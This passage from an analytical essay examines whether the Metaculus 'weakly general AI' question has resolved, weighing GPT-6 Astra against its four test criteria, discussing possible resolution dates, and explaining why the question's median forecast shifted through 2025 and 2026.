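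A developer could also train one model on the tests themselves. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity* gives the hypothetical example of fine-tuning GPT-5 on SAT problems, WinoGrande and Montezuma's Revenge. It argues that the result would be a single system because the same weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) would handle every task, and the model could still explain its answers.

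This seems right about the structure of such a model, but it fits less well with Aguirre's phrase "a single system applicable to many problems", since the same piece concedes that fine-tuning on one task probably makes a network worse at dissimilar ones. A model fine-tuned on exactly three tests might be one system but not a very general one. The fine-tuning might also have made it worse at conversation, which the fourth test requires.

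Astra avoids this objection if the public version can pass without special training. If it needs fine-tuning to convince Loebner judges, the fine-tuned version would have to take the other three tests too. The same applies to later updates. Companies replace their models often, so someone who tests a model on Winograd schemas in October and with human judges in the spring should check that it is still the same model.

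### The case for holding to the written criteria

No system seems to have published results on all four tests, let alone passed all four. GPT-4 comes closest, with results on three. It passed the SAT test, narrowly missed on WinoGrande, and convinced fewer judges that it was human than real people did in a two-party Turing test. The only evidence of Astra's performance on these tests appears to be Krug's video. No published experiment has tested Astra with Loebner-style judges.

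A system may also do something impressive without doing it reliably. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, was impressed by Astra's ability to build a working model of an unfamiliar game. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the robustness of that ability the key question, and complained that enthusiasts had got an early look at the model while sceptics hadn't. He also expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer, which is possible for Winograd schemas, the SAT and most of the Atari game, but not for the Turing test, the only one of the four where Aguirre wrote "reliably".

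Some people who follow the question think forecasters should stick to the written criteria, however impressive the models become. Metaculus scores forecasts against those criteria, not against a general feeling that AGI is near. They thought even a median forecast of 2027 was unreasonably early, because public chatbots refuse some requests in ways that reveal they are machines, and because the question then limited the SAT exams allowed in the training data, a limit that no longer applies.

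A common reply is that written criteria can lag far behind the technology. This reply is much stronger by late 2026, because most of what Astra lacks seems to be routine testing and documentation. A hobbyist could run WinoGrande, photograph an old SAT and repeat the Montezuma's Revenge run with a full log, all for little money. A strict panel could still object that nobody has shown Astra images of the SAT pages, even though OpenAI can credibly say that it has helped with open problems in mathematics.

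A Turing test with informed judges would provide new information, because nobody knows how Astra would do after 25 minutes with someone who understands how language models fail. One optimist offered to bet that less than $100,000 of extra training would bring an earlier generation of models up to the level of a typical person in such a test. That could well be true, but somebody would have to do the training and then recruit the judges. Until that happens, forecasters who disagree about whether Astra would pass are disagreeing about its ability.

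### What OpenAI, Aguirre and Metaculus have said

OpenAI has come close to declaring AGI but has not made the statement that Aguirre's procedure requires. At Astra's launch on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to believe that the AGI era had begun, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* asked in its headline whether Astra had really demonstrated general intelligence.

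Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, read Brockman's remark as a historical claim that people may look back on Astra as the start of an era, as they do with the first smartphone, even though that phone lacked many features of later ones. This is very different from saying that OpenAI had measured AGI and Astra had passed. Bauschard's own verdict was "Proto-AGI".

OpenAI's written announcement is more specific, but its headline results are for other things: research mathematics, cybersecurity, computer use, scientific work and ARC-AGI-3. Most of these are much harder than an SAT. The results make it easier to believe that Astra could meet Aguirre's criteria, but they don't amount to a "confident credible statement" that it does.

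If OpenAI did make such a statement, people would still have to decide whether to believe it. One Manifold trader objected to relying on the industry's judgement, comparing it to asking car salesmen how good the car is. This hardly matters for the SAT, since anyone can check the result, but OpenAI's assurance that a system had passed the Turing test would be worth little without transcripts and a description of the judges. The company may also see no advantage in advertising that its product can pass for a person.

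Neither Aguirre nor Metaculus seems to have said publicly since September whether Astra qualifies, and there is no sign that Aguirre has appointed the two experts. A panel is needed only when people disagree about a particular system. Krug, who was best placed to argue for Astra, doubted that the run met the exact terms.

This silence is weak evidence against Astra, because Metaculus questions can stay open long after they are due. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* describes a person who had written many of the site's unresolved AI questions and planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks. A note added 18 months later reads "this did not happen".

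### Possible resolution dates

The date depends on which system the panel accepts and on what it counts as a public description of the system's capabilities.

| Reading | System | Resolution date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The spirit of the question, with separate systems allowed | GPT-3 and Agent57 | 2020 |
| The spirit of the question, with allowances for poor vision | Operator | January 2025 |
| Ability is enough, and the launch announcement described it | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 |
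| Ability is enough, but a public report must cover the game | GPT-6 Astra | the day of Krug's video in September 2026 |
| Every test needs a public result | Astra or a later model | the day the last result appears |

The two earliest dates come from whybyfire, and neither is convincing. The 2020 date combines results from two separate systems. koratkar's case for Operator depended on the other three criteria being "long since saturated", including a Turing test that koratkar described as two hours long. Aguirre's criterion doesn't specify two hours, and even Jones and Bergen's longer games, which came later, lasted only 15 minutes.

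If the panel accepts that Astra is capable enough, choosing the launch date over the video date would barely change anyone's score, because both are in September 2026.

The Turing test could change the date much more. If a university ran a proper Loebner-style test on Astra in March 2027 and Astra passed, March 2027 would seem a more natural date than September 2026, because no earlier public report would have described the ability in doubt. One could still argue for September 2026, because Astra would have had the ability all along and OpenAI had already described it as a general-purpose model.

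The question is about the *first* weakly general system, and Astra may not be it. Krug's run shows that Astra could play the game in September, but it doesn't rule out that earlier models could have done so with an equally good harness. If someone later gets GPT-5.6 Sol through all 24 rooms, and the panel thinks it could also have passed the other tests, the correct date would arguably be before Astra's launch. Hardly anyone has a reason to test superseded models this way, and outsiders can't test a model once the company withdraws it.

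The most defensible position in December 2026 is that no date applies yet. Astra is the leading candidate, and a panel willing to infer from other evidence that it would pass the Turing test could choose September 2026. But the Turing test is the hardest of the four, and past models' results on it have depended heavily on their instructions and on who was judging.

### Why the forecast moved later

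The Decoder reported in July 2023 that the median had been October 2042 about a year before. If so, the comparison in Mollick's March post is right only if the median fell by more than 14 years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This is possible, because the forecast was moving very quickly and "about a year" is imprecise. But the comparison depends heavily on which month of 2022 one picks.

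The later drift is easier to document. Between the end of June 2025 and 20 June 2026, the median forecast moved more than 16 months later, so the predicted date was further away at the end of that period than at the start.

Some of this is the ordinary effect of waiting. If a forecaster puts some probability on an early date and nothing happens by then, that probability has to go somewhere. Let *F* be the share of an old forecast that lay before today. If the event hasn't happened and there is no other news, the new median is the date by which the old forecast reached a cumulative probability of:

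(1 + *F*) / 2

In the June 2025 forecast on Anthony's question page, the cumulative probability was 25% by 20 November 2025, 50% by 7 February 2027 and 75% by 4 December 2029. Spreading the probability evenly between those dates gives about 32% by 20 March 2026. With the dates before then ruled out, the new median should be the date when the old forecast reached 66%, halfway between 32% and 100%, which is in November 2028.

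The actual median on 20 March 2026 was 11 April 2028, according to a copy kept by the AI safety reference site Longterm Wiki. That is seven months earlier than would be expected from waiting alone. On this rough calculation, other news over those nine months led forecasters to expect an earlier date, but the lack of a qualifying system pushed the median later by a larger amount.

The calculation assumes that forecasters ruled out each date as it passed. The panel can choose a past date, but the 25th percentiles suggest that most forecasters ruled those dates out.

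Forecasts for the companion question on "general AI" also suggest that people hadn't become more pessimistic about the technology. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* gives the February forecast.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | not given | April 2033 |
| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 |
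| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Between late July and late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

From October to March, the median for the easier question moved six months later, while the median for the harder one moved ten months earlier. A forecaster who thought AI was slowing down should have moved both later. By June, the median for the harder question had moved partway back, but it was still four months earlier than in October.

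The obvious explanation is that something specific to the easier question was making its forecast date later. It doesn't seem to have been the Atari game. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected AI to meet the much stricter 30-minute limit for Montezuma's Revenge almost 18 months before the median date for weakly general AI. Only 62 people made that forecast, so it may not represent the larger group. If it does, forecasters expected the delay to come from the Turing test, or from the need for somebody to run the tests and make a ruling.

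Forecasters' published reasons are little help. Metaculus lets forecasters list "key factors" and vote on their importance. In late October 2025, the top factor on Anthony's question was a war between China and Taiwan, with 27 votes. Another was an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, with 22 votes. None of the five factors listed mentioned any of the four tests.

Actual progress doesn't explain the drift either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of results, a period that includes nearly all of the drift. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Those who had overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they were off only slightly.

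The forecast therefore seems to have depended partly on what AI systems could do and partly on how the question would be ruled on, with the ruling mattering more as the models improved. In 2020, a forecaster could reasonably ignore the panel because no system was close to passing. By early 2026, a forecaster could believe that systems nearly had the required abilities and still choose 2028, because nobody was organising a Loebner-style test.

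In the latest readings, however, both medians moved earlier, by more than nine months for weakly general AI and about 27 months for general AI. Commenting also increased, with the weakly general AI question gaining 25 comments between March and June and another 65 by the latest reading. Because both medians moved, the change seems more likely to reflect a new view of what AI can do.

It isn't clear whether Astra caused it, because the reading could be from any time between late July and late October. The reading's 25th percentile was 23 September 2026. If the reading is from October, a quarter of the combined forecast was on dates already past, which would mean many forecasters expected the panel to accept a system that already existed. A July reading would mean only that they expected a qualifying system soon.
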